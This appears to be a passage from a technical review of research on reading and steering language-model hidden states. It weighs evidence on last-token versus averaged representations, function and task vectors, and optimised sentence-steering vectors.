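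The benefit of averaging could mean that each state holds a different part of the scene. It could also mean that every state holds the same information, mixed with a lot of noise about the current word, which averaging would remove. When Wang and colleagues paired captions with the wrong images as a control, the benefit disappeared. This rules out the possibility that averaging would help with any data, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, the information is hard to read from one generated token.

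The result doesn't apply to the final prompt token. When Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the prompt, the average did no better than single tokens near the end of the prompt. Early prompt tokens cannot attend to what follows, so including them can dilute the average. The last of the 128 generated tokens was also an arbitrary place to read, because the text stopped at a fixed length, in one sample at the word "Now".

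Another of their experiments counts against premise 1. When they put the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a response, the states at those words agreed much better with the images, although the phrase mentions nothing in the scene. These states held information that neither the current word nor the next one expressed.

A second piece of evidence for averaging comes from agents, language models that work through a task in many steps. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the step where a failed run first went wrong. Their method represents each step as one vector and scores the step by how little of that vector lies along certain directions that ordinary steps share. On one benchmark, using Qwen3.5-9B, the method picked the right step 39.15% of the time with mean pooling and 29.10% with the hidden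 state at the step's last token. On another, both versions were right 21.01% of the time. They conclude that the final state "mostly reflects what comes next", which is close to premise 1.

The gap may overstate the difference, because their tests of single design choices generally start from settings selected for the full method, which uses mean pooling. The last token may therefore have been tested with a layer and directions chosen for mean pooling. The two models they tested also got identical last-token scores on two of the four benchmarks, 29.10% on one and 22.99% on the other. That could be chance, or both scores could reflect something simple, such as a step's position, more than its content.

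Both of these experiments only read states, but in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) tested how the position they read states from affected steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked mathematics problems in English, followed by a question in one of 12 other languages. To help the model work across the two languages, they added a language vector to the states at parts of the prompt. They computed this vector as the difference between the states for parallel texts in the two languages.

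| Vector added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| Language vector, mean pooling | 65.87% |
| Language vector, last token | 59.92% |
| Random vector of matched length | 62.43% |

The last-token vector did worse than a random one, perhaps because of how Kirtane and Huang built their texts. Each text was a series of questions and answers, with the worked reasoning in English in both versions. The last token therefore came just after the same English reasoning in both versions, far from the last words in the other language. Averaging over tokens included the questions, where the languages differed. The result is good evidence against reading at the end of these texts, but weaker evidence about last tokens in general.

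Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, found a similar advantage for personas, such as an assistant that uses emoji. Their prompts combined a persona instruction with a math problem. They trained a linear classifier to detect the persona, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until a linear classifier did no better than chance. The removed directions form a subspace, and scaling a hidden state's component in that subspace strengthens or weakens the persona.

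Averaging hidden states over the whole prompt gave stronger control than using the last token or averaging over the instruction alone. Its advantage over the instruction-only average suggests that traces of the persona in the hidden states of the mathematics problem helped too. The comparison covered only the emoji persona at one layer.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) also preferred averaging in *Persona Vectors*, where they found that averages over response tokens gave more effective steering vectors than prompt tokens did. That comparison changes both which tokens are used and whether the text shows the trait, since the prompt only contains a request for it.

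### Where the last token does as well

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that probes mostly worked better on the hidden state at the last token than with pooling across tokens. They built probes in three models to detect whether an answer to a question is true and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. They compared the last token with mean pooling and with max pooling, which scores every token and keeps the highest score.

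| Property and model | AUROC, last token | Change with mean pooling | Change with max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truth, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truth, Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

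The last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Six of those eight results were against max pooling, but that comparison was uneven because, as Sadeghi and Becker point out, they fitted the direction to last-token states and then applied it to every token. They fitted a new direction for mean pooling, and there the last token was significantly better in two comparisons, while the other four differences were not significant.

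Still, the first column is enough to reject the claim that the last token's hidden state lacks global information. The sentiment probe used at most the first 120 words of a review, so the last token of a longer review was wherever the text was cut. The hidden state at that one token separated positive from negative reviews almost perfectly.

The small differences between the two properties also make sense. An answer can become false with its final word, and only the last token can attend to the whole answer. A reviewer usually expresses an opinion many times, so averaging over the review's tokens loses little and may even help.

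Other evidence suggests that no single way of reading hidden states is best for every task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concern environmental, social or governance matters, using 2,000 sentences for each topic. The most accurate probe for environmental sentences read the last token and scored 95.1%. The most accurate probes for the other two topics used max pooling and scored 92.2% for social and 86.4% for governance. The texts were short and came from one field, and each sentence was placed inside a fixed statement meant to direct the model to the topic, which may have improved the last-token results.

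Hazenoot and colleagues also made paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about a topic. A probe on the hidden states averaged across tokens tracked that number better than vectors read from the last token, though the two also differed in how they were trained. Averaging may be better suited to measuring how much of something a text contains than to detecting whether it is present. If so, it would be a natural way to measure how much of a style a long response contains.

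### What the state holds before the response begins

When a probe reads the last token of a review, the review is already complete. Premise 1 is mainly about the hidden state before the model writes its response, so the harder test is whether that state predicts the response.

*Future Lens* (2023) reported that a single hidden state in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was enough at some layers to predict tokens a few positions ahead with more than 48% accuracy. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of prompts, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted properties of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, which character a story would choose, and the answer at the end of a multiple-choice solution.

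Chen and colleagues found something similar for personas. How far the state at the final prompt token lay along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the response showed. Much of the correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt, such as instructions for or against the trait, and it was weaker among prompts of the same kind.

These findings contradict premise 1 if "mainly serves the next word" means that the state reveals little else. They don't show that the model has a plan, because a probe could predict length by recognising the type of request. A request for a proof, for example, usually gets a longer response than a request for a date. Information about the next word can also be information about the whole response. In the models that Liu and colleagues studied, reasoning that opened with "Okay" was much longer than reasoning that opened with "To",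 so a state that only determined the first word would predict the length fairly well.

Sadeghi and Becker tested part of this with 4,000 short factual questions. They allowed "I don't know" as an answer and collected six answers to each question from every model. A probe at the last prompt token predicted whether none of the six answers would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.915 in Llama, 0.945 in Qwen and 0.933 in Gemma.

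Much of this success probably came from predicting "I don't know". Abstaining was the model's most probable response to 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer, depending on the model, and the first word can determine whether it abstains. But the probe detected more than uncertainty about that word. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. The probe was better in all three models at separating questions with and without a correct answer. It was no better than entropy at separating uncertain errors, where the model's answers varied, from confident ones, where it repeated the same mistake.

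### Four last tokens in one chat prompt

A chat model's template adds several tokens after the user's words, and "the last token" could refer to any of them. The template of Llama-3.1-8B adds four: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The line break is the last token of the prompt, but the model can attend to the user's full request at all four.

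*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* compares vectors read at each of them. Some example prompts included an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage, and others did not. The vectors were then added at every token, so only the reading position varied. The percentages are the shares of concepts that the vectors steered successfully:

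| Kind of concept | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Love of a place | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% |
| Academic experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% |

The final prompt token is an excellent place to read moods but a poor place to read fears, so testing only one of them would be misleading. Reading three tokens earlier lowers the result for moods from 96.9% to 72.5% and raises it for fears from 12.1% to 74.5%.

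Premise 1 doesn't predict this pattern. At the first three tokens, the template fixes what comes next, so predicting the next token takes almost no information about the request. The model has to choose a real word only at the line break. If choosing that word displaced all other information, the line break should be the worst place to read and the other three should be similar. Instead, the line break comes third, ahead of "assistant", and the opening marker does more than twice as well on average as "assistant", which immediately follows it.

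Attention explains some of the differences. For each layer, the researchers chose whichever of the four tokens attended most strongly to the instruction in the example prompts. This raised the average to 78.2%, higher than for any fixed token. The chosen tokens also tended to be the ones that had worked best, such as the opening marker for fears. All four tokens can attend to the instruction, but how strongly each one does depends on the concept and the layer.

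An experiment that reads the hidden state at "the last token" and fails has therefore tested only one template token. Repeating it at the neighbouring tokens takes little compute and would show whether the failure is related to reading a single state.

### A direction that reads well may steer badly

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the states for true and false answers differ by (4, 1) on average. Within each group, the first number has variance 16 and the second has variance 0.25. If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives (0.25, 4). The probe gives much more weight to the second number because it separates the groups more reliably. Adding the probe's vector to a state would barely change the first number, where the group averages differ most. Adding the difference in means, (4, 1), would change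 both numbers in the same proportion as the average difference between the groups.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether real states behave this way. They built a range of directions between the two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how the states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction accounts for this variation, like the probe in the example, and when λ is very large, it becomes Δμ. To compare steering fairly, the strength was set so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

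In all three models, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering, for both truthfulness and sentiment. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ used as a probe. Directions closer to Δμ worked best for steering. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with Δμ. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well.

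AUROC comparisons between the last token and averaging therefore don't settle which gives the better steering vector. The experiments on languages, personas and template tokens are better evidence, because they measured the effect of steering.

A vector computed from the hidden states at the last token can control at least some behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker used the factual questions again and computed Δμ at the last prompt token, as the direction from questions that got a correct answer to questions that did not. Steering along Δμ raised the rate of "I don't know" on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. On confident errors, Δμ raised the rate by only 2 to 5 points. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a random direction did so about as often.

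The edit began at the last prompt token and continued through the answer, so the experiment did not test a one-time edit. The answers were also at most 24 tokens long, and the first word or two usually determines whether the model says "I don't know". Testing whether a single state can control longer text requires a different kind of experiment, such as those researchers have run with function vectors and with vectors optimised to produce a whole sentence.

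## Function vectors and the step from one-word answers to longer output

Function vectors are a good test of premise 2, that a vector read at one token captures what matters for one token. Researchers compute a function vector only from the last tokens of prompts, yet adding it can make a model do a task such as translating a word or finding its opposite. Most of these tasks end after a word or two, so there is less evidence for longer outputs.

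### How to build a function vector

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "big: small, wet: dry, hot:", it will probably write "cold", even without an instruction to give opposites. A prompt that contains only "hot:" is called a zero-shot prompt because it has no examples, and it doesn't indicate which task the user wants done.

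Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether any hidden state represents the task itself. They first averaged GPT-J's hidden states at the last token across many antonym prompts, then added this average to the model's hidden states on zero-shot prompts. When they added it at layer 12, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

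They then looked for the attention heads that supply the information. Only attention moves information between tokens, so whatever the last token's state contains about the examples must have come through the heads. Their search, a form of causal mediation analysis, has four steps:

1. For each head j in layer ℓ, average its output a at the last token over the example prompts P for task t: ā_ℓj = (1/|P|) Σ a_ℓj(p).
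2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "big" might go with "dry" and the model can no longer infer the task. Run the model on this shuffled prompt p̃, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the correct answer y becomes: effect = P(y | p̃, head replaced) − P(y | p̃).
3. Average the effect over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
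4. Add up the average outputs of the top heads for the task: v_t = Σ ā_ℓj.

Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.10 after shuffled examples and 0.25 when a head's output is replaced with its average output. That head's effect is then 0.15. Of GPT-J's 448 heads, Todd and colleagues used the 10 with the largest effects. These heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues used the same 10 heads for every task, changing only the average outputs.

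The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, with each vector added at layer 9:

| Prompt | No vector | Average hidden state | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| Zero-shot | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |

The test included only questions that GPT-J answers correctly after ten proper examples, so the 57.5% measures how much of an existing ability the vector brought out. In Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, the vector raised zero-shot accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

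Both vectors in the table come from the last token, but on zero-shot prompts the function vector works six times as often as the plain average. The plain average includes everything in the hidden state, while the function vector includes only what a few relevant heads contributed. So when a last-token vector fails, the failure may have little to do with the position it was read from.

Roee Hendel and colleagues independently found a similar vector, the task vector, in the same year. A task vector is the whole hidden state at the last token of an example prompt, taken from one layer. It replaces the hidden state in the new prompt, whereas a function vector is added to that state.

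### From one word to five tokens

The six tasks in the table are finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating English words into French, and forming past tenses and plurals. Each answer is a single word, so good results on these tasks can't show whether the vector would control a paragraph.

Todd and colleagues also tested function vectors in ordinary sentences, letting GPT-J write five tokens and checking whether the right word appeared. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the correct antonym appeared 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. They added the vector at the final prompt token and again at each later prediction, so the experiment does not show whether the first edit alone would have been enough. Five tokens are also too few to see an edit's effect fade.

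In one example, Todd and colleagues took the vector for translating single English words into French and added it to a prompt that asked for a synonym of "link". GPT-J wrote "lien", the French word for "link", and then continued with a sentence in French about that word. They report that this vector sometimes translates the whole sentence.

The repeated edits may have pushed each new word towards French, in which case a vector read at one position also works at others, contrary to premise 2. Or the first French words may have made more French likely, whatever the later edits did. Premise 2 could still be true in that case, but the switch to French would not have needed an edit at every step. A run with only the first edit would have helped distinguish these explanations.

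### Four ways to fit and apply an edit

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) ran the most direct test on longer output in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They separately varied where they read an edit and where they wrote it, using tasks that take many words to answer.

Their method, the Linear Task Vector, tries to reproduce the effect of examples without putting them in the prompt. Let h be the last token's final-layer state for a question alone, and h_ex the state for the same question after examples. The method fits a matrix W so that Wh comes as close as possible to the difference between the two states, by minimising

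Σ ‖(h_ex − h) − Wh‖² + λ‖W‖²

over 256 training questions. The second term keeps the entries of W small. For a new question, the method adds v = Wh to the final-layer state, and the model picks its next word from the result.

The added vector therefore depends on the question, unlike an ordinary steering vector, and this matters a great deal at the final layer. On eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5% on zero-shot prompts with no edit and 75.2% with the linear mapping. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the mapping with a fixed vector equal to the average difference between the two states, accuracy fell to 55.7%.

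For longer output they used English-to-French translation, summaries and GSM8K. They fitted W either on states at the final prompt token only or on states at every step of responses written with examples. They then applied it either once, for the first word, or at every step:

| Positions used to fit W | Positions edited | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
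| No edit, zero-shot | None | 28.35 | 22.89 | 22.33% |
| No edit, examples in the prompt | None | 35.68 | 36.12 | 49.67% |
| First | First | 30.46 | 26.01 | 20.44% |
| All | First | 30.11 | 25.81 | 20.44% |
| All | All | 29.90 | 25.85 | 28.56% |
| First | All | 17.17 | 20.99 | 1.56% |

BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how much a text overlaps with a reference translation or summary, and higher scores are better. The scores are averages over three sets of examples.

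The two rows with W fitted at all positions differ only in which positions are edited, so they give the cleanest comparison of schedules. On GSM8K, editing every step raised accuracy from 20.44% to 28.56%. On translation and summaries, the changes were −0.21 and +0.04 points, both well within the variation between runs.

Like the last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues, these edits leave the stored keys and values unchanged, so a one-time edit can influence a response only through its first word. Every improvement from a first-position edit in the table therefore came from changing the first word and letting the model continue without further edits. Translation improved by about two BLEU points, possibly because the first word often determines whether the model starts translating at once or begins with something else.

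Continuing the edit did not help with translation or summarization, which goes against a simple version of premise 4. A translation can go wrong at any word, and a summary has to be accurate throughout, so a reader has to check the whole text of either. Continuing the edit did help with the mathematics problems. The stored states could not pass the edit on, so the extra accuracy had to come from changing word choices at later steps. An edit in a middle layer might have needed fewer repetitions, because later tokens could have attended to it.

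The first-word edit also did not improve accuracy on GSM8K, which was about two points lower than with no edit, though scores varied by more than a point between runs. Sinii and colleagues had raised mathematical accuracy by about 10 points by starting answers with "To", but they used a different model and trained a vector specifically to produce correct answers. Kwon and colleagues instead imitated the state that follows worked examples. A first word that suits a response to a prompt with examples may not help much when the prompt has none.

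Real examples worked much better than any of the edits. The edit fitted and applied at every position recovered about 21% of the examples' benefit for translation, 22% for summaries and 23% for mathematics.

### Why accuracy fell to 1.56%

The last row of the table seems to strongly support premise 2. When Kwon and colleagues applied the edit at every step, fitting it on the first position ruined the mathematics, while fitting it on all positions helped. When they applied it only once, where they fitted W made almost no difference, so the damage comes from using a first-position mapping at later positions.

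Premise 2 predicts this, but there are narrower explanations. Premise 1 is most accurate at the final layer, so at the first position the difference between the two states mostly reflects which words should open the response. Applying the same mapping in the middle of a calculation might keep favouring opening words. An edit in a middle layer, where most steering takes place, might not have this problem.

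The matrix W may also be a cause. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so W has almost 17 million entries. When Kwon and colleagues used only the first position, they fitted W to just 256 states, all from the same point in the prompt. States in the middle of a solution are quite different, and multiplying them by W can give a vector unlike anything in the training data. Using every position supplies many more states, including the kind that W is applied to later. A fixed steering vector would not have this problem, because it is the same at every step.

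Fixed vectors have a different weakness in long text. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) describes fixed in-context vectors as brittle for long medical reports, because they make the same change even when the model's text drifts away from the reference text used in training. The proposed replacement is a small network that computes a new edit from the hidden state at each step:

edit at step t = W_up σ(W_down h_t)

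Here W_down compresses the state to a much shorter vector, σ is a nonlinear function, and W_up restores the original length. Like the best GSM8K variant, this method edits every step, but the edit depends on what the model has written so far, which is impossible with a schedule that repeats one vector.

### Precise tasks and broad behaviours

Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which Sheng Liu and colleagues had introduced for broader changes such as making text less toxic. An in-context vector comes from the differences between hidden states for pairs of examples, one with the desired behaviour and one without. Brumley and Kwon's team added the in-context vector at every layer and token, but the function vector at only one layer.

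They tested precise tasks, where one word is correct, and broad behaviours, where a classifier judges the text. Three results from 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models show the pattern:

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Write non-toxic text | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Write positive text | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

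Function vectors also did better on the other precise tasks (antonyms, synonyms and capital cities). They did worse than using no vector at all on the two broad behaviours, although the toxicity result varied widely between runs.

The vector read at the last token handles one-word answers, while the vector added at every token handles broad behaviour. This fits the argument for editing everywhere, but it can't show that the edited token positions caused the difference, because the researchers never changed them separately. The two methods also differ in how the researchers computed the vectors and how many layers they edited, and they tuned the strength of the in-context vectors only.

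The number of layers seems to matter. Adding the function vector at two middle layers improved its average score on broad behaviours by up to 21.36%. However, function vectors got worse at precise tasks as the number of layers increased, and the text began to break down beyond two layers. In-context vectors became weaker when Brumley and colleagues added them at fewer layers.

Some of the in-context vectors' success also came with less fluent text. A score that falls as text becomes repetitive dropped from 3.49 to 2.74 for non-toxic text and from 3.52 to 2.37 for positive text. One steered response was little more than the label "A:" repeated. The researchers graded behaviour only for responses that scored above 2.0, so the high percentages leave out the most repetitive responses. Another format for the examples gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering.

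Brumley and colleagues suggest that function vectors fail on broad behaviours because no small set of heads controls them. The top heads had only small effects on those tasks, and function vectors worked best where the effects were large. However, a head's effect was measured by the probability of one correct token. A head that makes every word slightly politer would score poorly even if it had a large effect on the whole response. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues scored heads on whole responses instead, and could usually steer verse, refusal and criticism through at most 5% of the heads. The function vector may have failed on broad behaviours because heads were chosen by their effect on a single token, even if the last token was a good place to read from.

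### Failures on one-word tasks

Function vectors often fail even when the answer is one word. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. The 11 tasks involved word pairs, including antonyms, capital cities and translations in both directions. The study measured each model's accuracy on each task with five examples in the prompt, then how much of that accuracy a vector could recover without the examples.

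With settings close to the original ones, function vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors, whose only setting was the layer, reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. Even after the search, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in 24% of cases. These figures are optimistic because they use the best result from each search.

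The number of heads needed also varied. In a Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Translating from English into other languages tended to need more heads than translating into English. So it isn't always possible to isolate a task in a few heads, even when the answer is a single word.

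These results make failures on longer output harder to interpret, because a function vector that cannot make a particular model produce a paragraph might also fail to make it produce one correct word. A fair test would first show that the vector works on short answers in the same model before lengthening the output.

Some short tasks may need edits at more positions too. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that one injected vector may not contain enough information for complex tasks. Its prompts use an arrow to separate each question from its answer, and the usual method edits the hidden state only at the last arrow. The paper proposes editing at every arrow, each with its own vector, and reports that every arrow contributes to the model's ability to learn from the examples. All these edits are in the prompt, so editing more positions may help for reasons unrelated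 to the length of the response.

### Steering towards an answer that nobody can read

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that the next word often can't be found in a vector read at the last token or in the states the vector changes. This suggests that such vectors often don't mainly store information about the next word.

Nadaf built vectors for 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the difference between the mean final-token state with examples and the mean without them, whereas Todd and colleagues summed head outputs. To look for answers inside the model, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to a state from an earlier layer to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there.

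A task counted as steerable in a model if steering with the vectors produced the right answer more than 10% of the time. The answer counted as decodable if the lens, applied without steering, ranked it among the ten most likely tokens more than 10% of the time in at least one layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable, and 1 was neither.

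For capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at layer 4 gave up to 88.0% accuracy, while the lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time, or 7.8% when applied after steering. In a Mistral model, however, steering raised the rate at which the lens found the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%. A small trained neural network, which is a more flexible decoder, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases that the lens had missed.

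Part of the gap may be due to scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output, usually up to five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. An output of "the city of Paris" could therefore count as a steering success but a lens failure. At the last layer the lens gives the model's own next-word probabilities, so a reading of 7.8% alongside such high steering accuracy suggests that the expected token often wasn't the first one written. Three of the ten cases also involved naming the first letter of a word, which can easily appear inside some other output.

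The vectors themselves give clearer evidence. When Nadaf converted them directly into word probabilities, even vectors with more than 90% accuracy mostly favoured meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Todd and colleagues had earlier built new vectors to favour the same 100 top words as the originals. With these new vectors, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms and from 70.5% to 5.7% for capitalisation. It fell less for capital cities, from 83.2% to 58.1%. A function vector must therefore contain more than a list of likely answers. It seems to start a computation in later layers, such as finding the capital of the country in the prompt.

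### What happens to premise 2

Together, these experiments suggest that premise 2 overstates how much the reading position determines what a vector does. A function vector for antonyms produces one word because its examples all had one-word answers. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to read at the same token in prompts whose examples have long answers. Brumley and colleagues came close with pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. The function vectors failed in that test, but the researchers had chosen the heads using a score for a single token.

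There is better evidence for the narrower claim that an edit derived from one position may not work at very different positions. The collapse on GSM8K shows that this problem can be serious, at least for a fitted mapping at the final layer. Reading from many steps is therefore a sensible precaution for anyone who wants to edit every step. Some experiments support this by finding that averaging over tokens gives better vectors than using the last token, though not all comparisons do. None of this shows that an edit has to be repeated. In translation and summaries, Kwon and colleagues did just as well when they read and wrote once, at the same place.

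The evidence is weakest for longer output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate steering on multiple-choice questions and have studied open-ended text much less. The experiments on function vectors and task vectors also use short answers, of one word or a few tokens. Kwon and colleagues measured longer responses, but they edited only the final layer, where a single edit can affect later words only through the generated text. The harder case for premise 2 would be adding a vector once in an earlier layer and leaving the rest of a long response unedited.

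## Controlling a whole sentence with one vector

One edit in a middle layer can make a model write a whole sentence word for word, if the vector has been optimised for that sentence. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) showed this in GPT-2, a small transformer, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They found each vector through a search that started from random numbers, whereas function vectors come from the hidden states of example prompts.

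The 2022 work introduced the term "steering vector", whose meaning has since changed. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a retrospective on this research, gives the original definition as a vector that makes a model generate one exact sentence. Most researchers now use the term for a vector that pushes text towards a concept, such as politeness.

### Searching for the vector

The method started with an older kind of network. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, worked with LSTMs, recurrent networks that were common in language modelling before transformers replaced them. An LSTM processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, which it updates at each step. With an added vector z, the update is

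h_t = f(h_{t−1} + z, x_t)

where x_t is the current token and h_t is the new summary. These LSTMs had no way to look back at earlier tokens, so anything z contributed at the first step would have to survive every later update. Subramani, Bowman and Cho therefore added z at every step, because they expected its information to degrade otherwise. They didn't test an edit at the first step alone. Their reasoning resembles premise 3, that the effect of a single edit weakens as the response grows, and it is quite convincing for an LSTM. It is less convincing for a transformer, where the last word of a sentence can attend directly to the first token.

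The search for z is the same in both kinds of network. For a target sentence x_1, …, x_T, it looks for

ẑ = argmax over z of Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, z)

that is, the vector that makes the whole sentence most probable. The researchers feed the target sentence to the model with z added and compute the log probability of each correct token. They then work out how a small change to each number in z would affect the sum, adjust z to increase it, and repeat, for up to 500 steps in GPT-2. Only z changes, and the model's own weights stay frozen.

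To test the result, the researchers gave the model z and a start-of-sentence token, then let it generate the sentence. GPT-2 always took its most probable token, so the search for z had succeeded once every correct token ranked first. For the LSTMs, they used beam search, which keeps several likely partial sentences at each step and then picks the most probable one at the end.

The largest LSTM reached an exact-match score of 99% on 100 news sentences, using a vector of 4,096 numbers. Searching for the vectors with Adam, a standard optimiser, gave almost no recovery, so the researchers had to use a slower method. Recovery of random strings fell quickly beyond about 25 tokens.

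### One edit or many in GPT-2

The GPT-2 model had 117 million parameters, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Subramani, Suresh and Peters tested it on 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, the longest of which had up to 128 tokens. They measured recovery with BLEU-4, which compares the model's output with the target:

BLEU-4 = 100 · b · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

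Here p_1 is the share of single tokens in the output that also occur in the target, p_2 is the share of two-token sequences, and so on up to four-token sequences. The factor b lowers the score if the output is shorter than the target.

Suppose the target is "the desserts were very bland." and the model writes "the desserts were very tasty." Each has six tokens, counting the full stop. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-token sequences are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, which give a score of about 54 out of 100. One wrong word lowers the score this much because it also appears in half of the longer sequences.

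The researchers added z either at the first step only, which means at the beginning-of-sentence token, or at every step:

| Where z is added | First step only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, after attention | 99.80 | 100 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | 99.25 | 100 |
| All layers | 91.72 | 100 |
| Embedding (input to the first layer) | – | 33.99 |
| Output head (after the last layer) | – | 6.72 |

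At layer 6, the single edit fell short by an average of 0.2 points. Over 256 sentences, that adds up to about 51 points, roughly what one short sentence loses for one wrong word. Repeating the edit at every later token therefore barely improved the score.

In this experiment, choosing a suitable layer mattered far more than editing more positions. The model failed when z was added at the embedding or the output head, even though z was present at every step. At the output head, z adds the same amount to a given word's score at every step, so it can make "bland" more likely throughout the sentence but can't make it the fifth word. Subramani and colleagues suspect that editing the embedding fails because the model represents only low-level information there. This problem disappears within the first layer, where an edit after the attention step scored 33.25 and one after the MLP scored 97.68.

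The single edit was clearly worse only when the researchers added z in all layers, which meant one vector had to work at many depths. The search also adjusted the vector in much smaller steps than in the single-layer runs, so the search may have stopped too early. Either factor could have made a first-step edit harder to find, so the score alone doesn't show that the edit's effect faded.

The search found successful vectors reliably. It started from eight different random vectors and recovered 63 of 64 book sentences every time. Averaging the eight vectors for a sentence also worked, with a BLEU-4 score of 99.4. Restricting z to fewer dimensions had a larger effect, lowering the score to 83.29 with 384 dimensions and to 43.43 with 192.

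### Reading and writing at the same token

A vector added to the hidden state of the beginning-of-sentence token can determine the whole sentence, even though no probe could recover that sentence from the unedited state. The token is the same for every text and nothing comes before it, so its unedited hidden state is the same whatever the model goes on to write.

This separates what researchers can read at a position from what they can write there. Premise 1, that the last token's state mainly serves the next token, is about reading. Even if it were entirely true of unedited states, a suitable edit at the same position could still control much more than one token.

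The edit might reach later words through the stored keys and values or through the words already written. The second route is easier with ordinary text, because a language model can often guess how a sentence continues. Subramani and colleagues found that GPT-2 recovered real sentences best, shuffled sentences less well and random tokens worst. Recovery of random tokens was especially poor when z was added only at the first step. Recovery therefore seems to depend partly on the model's knowledge of language, and repeating the edit may help when the model would hardly ever write the target text.

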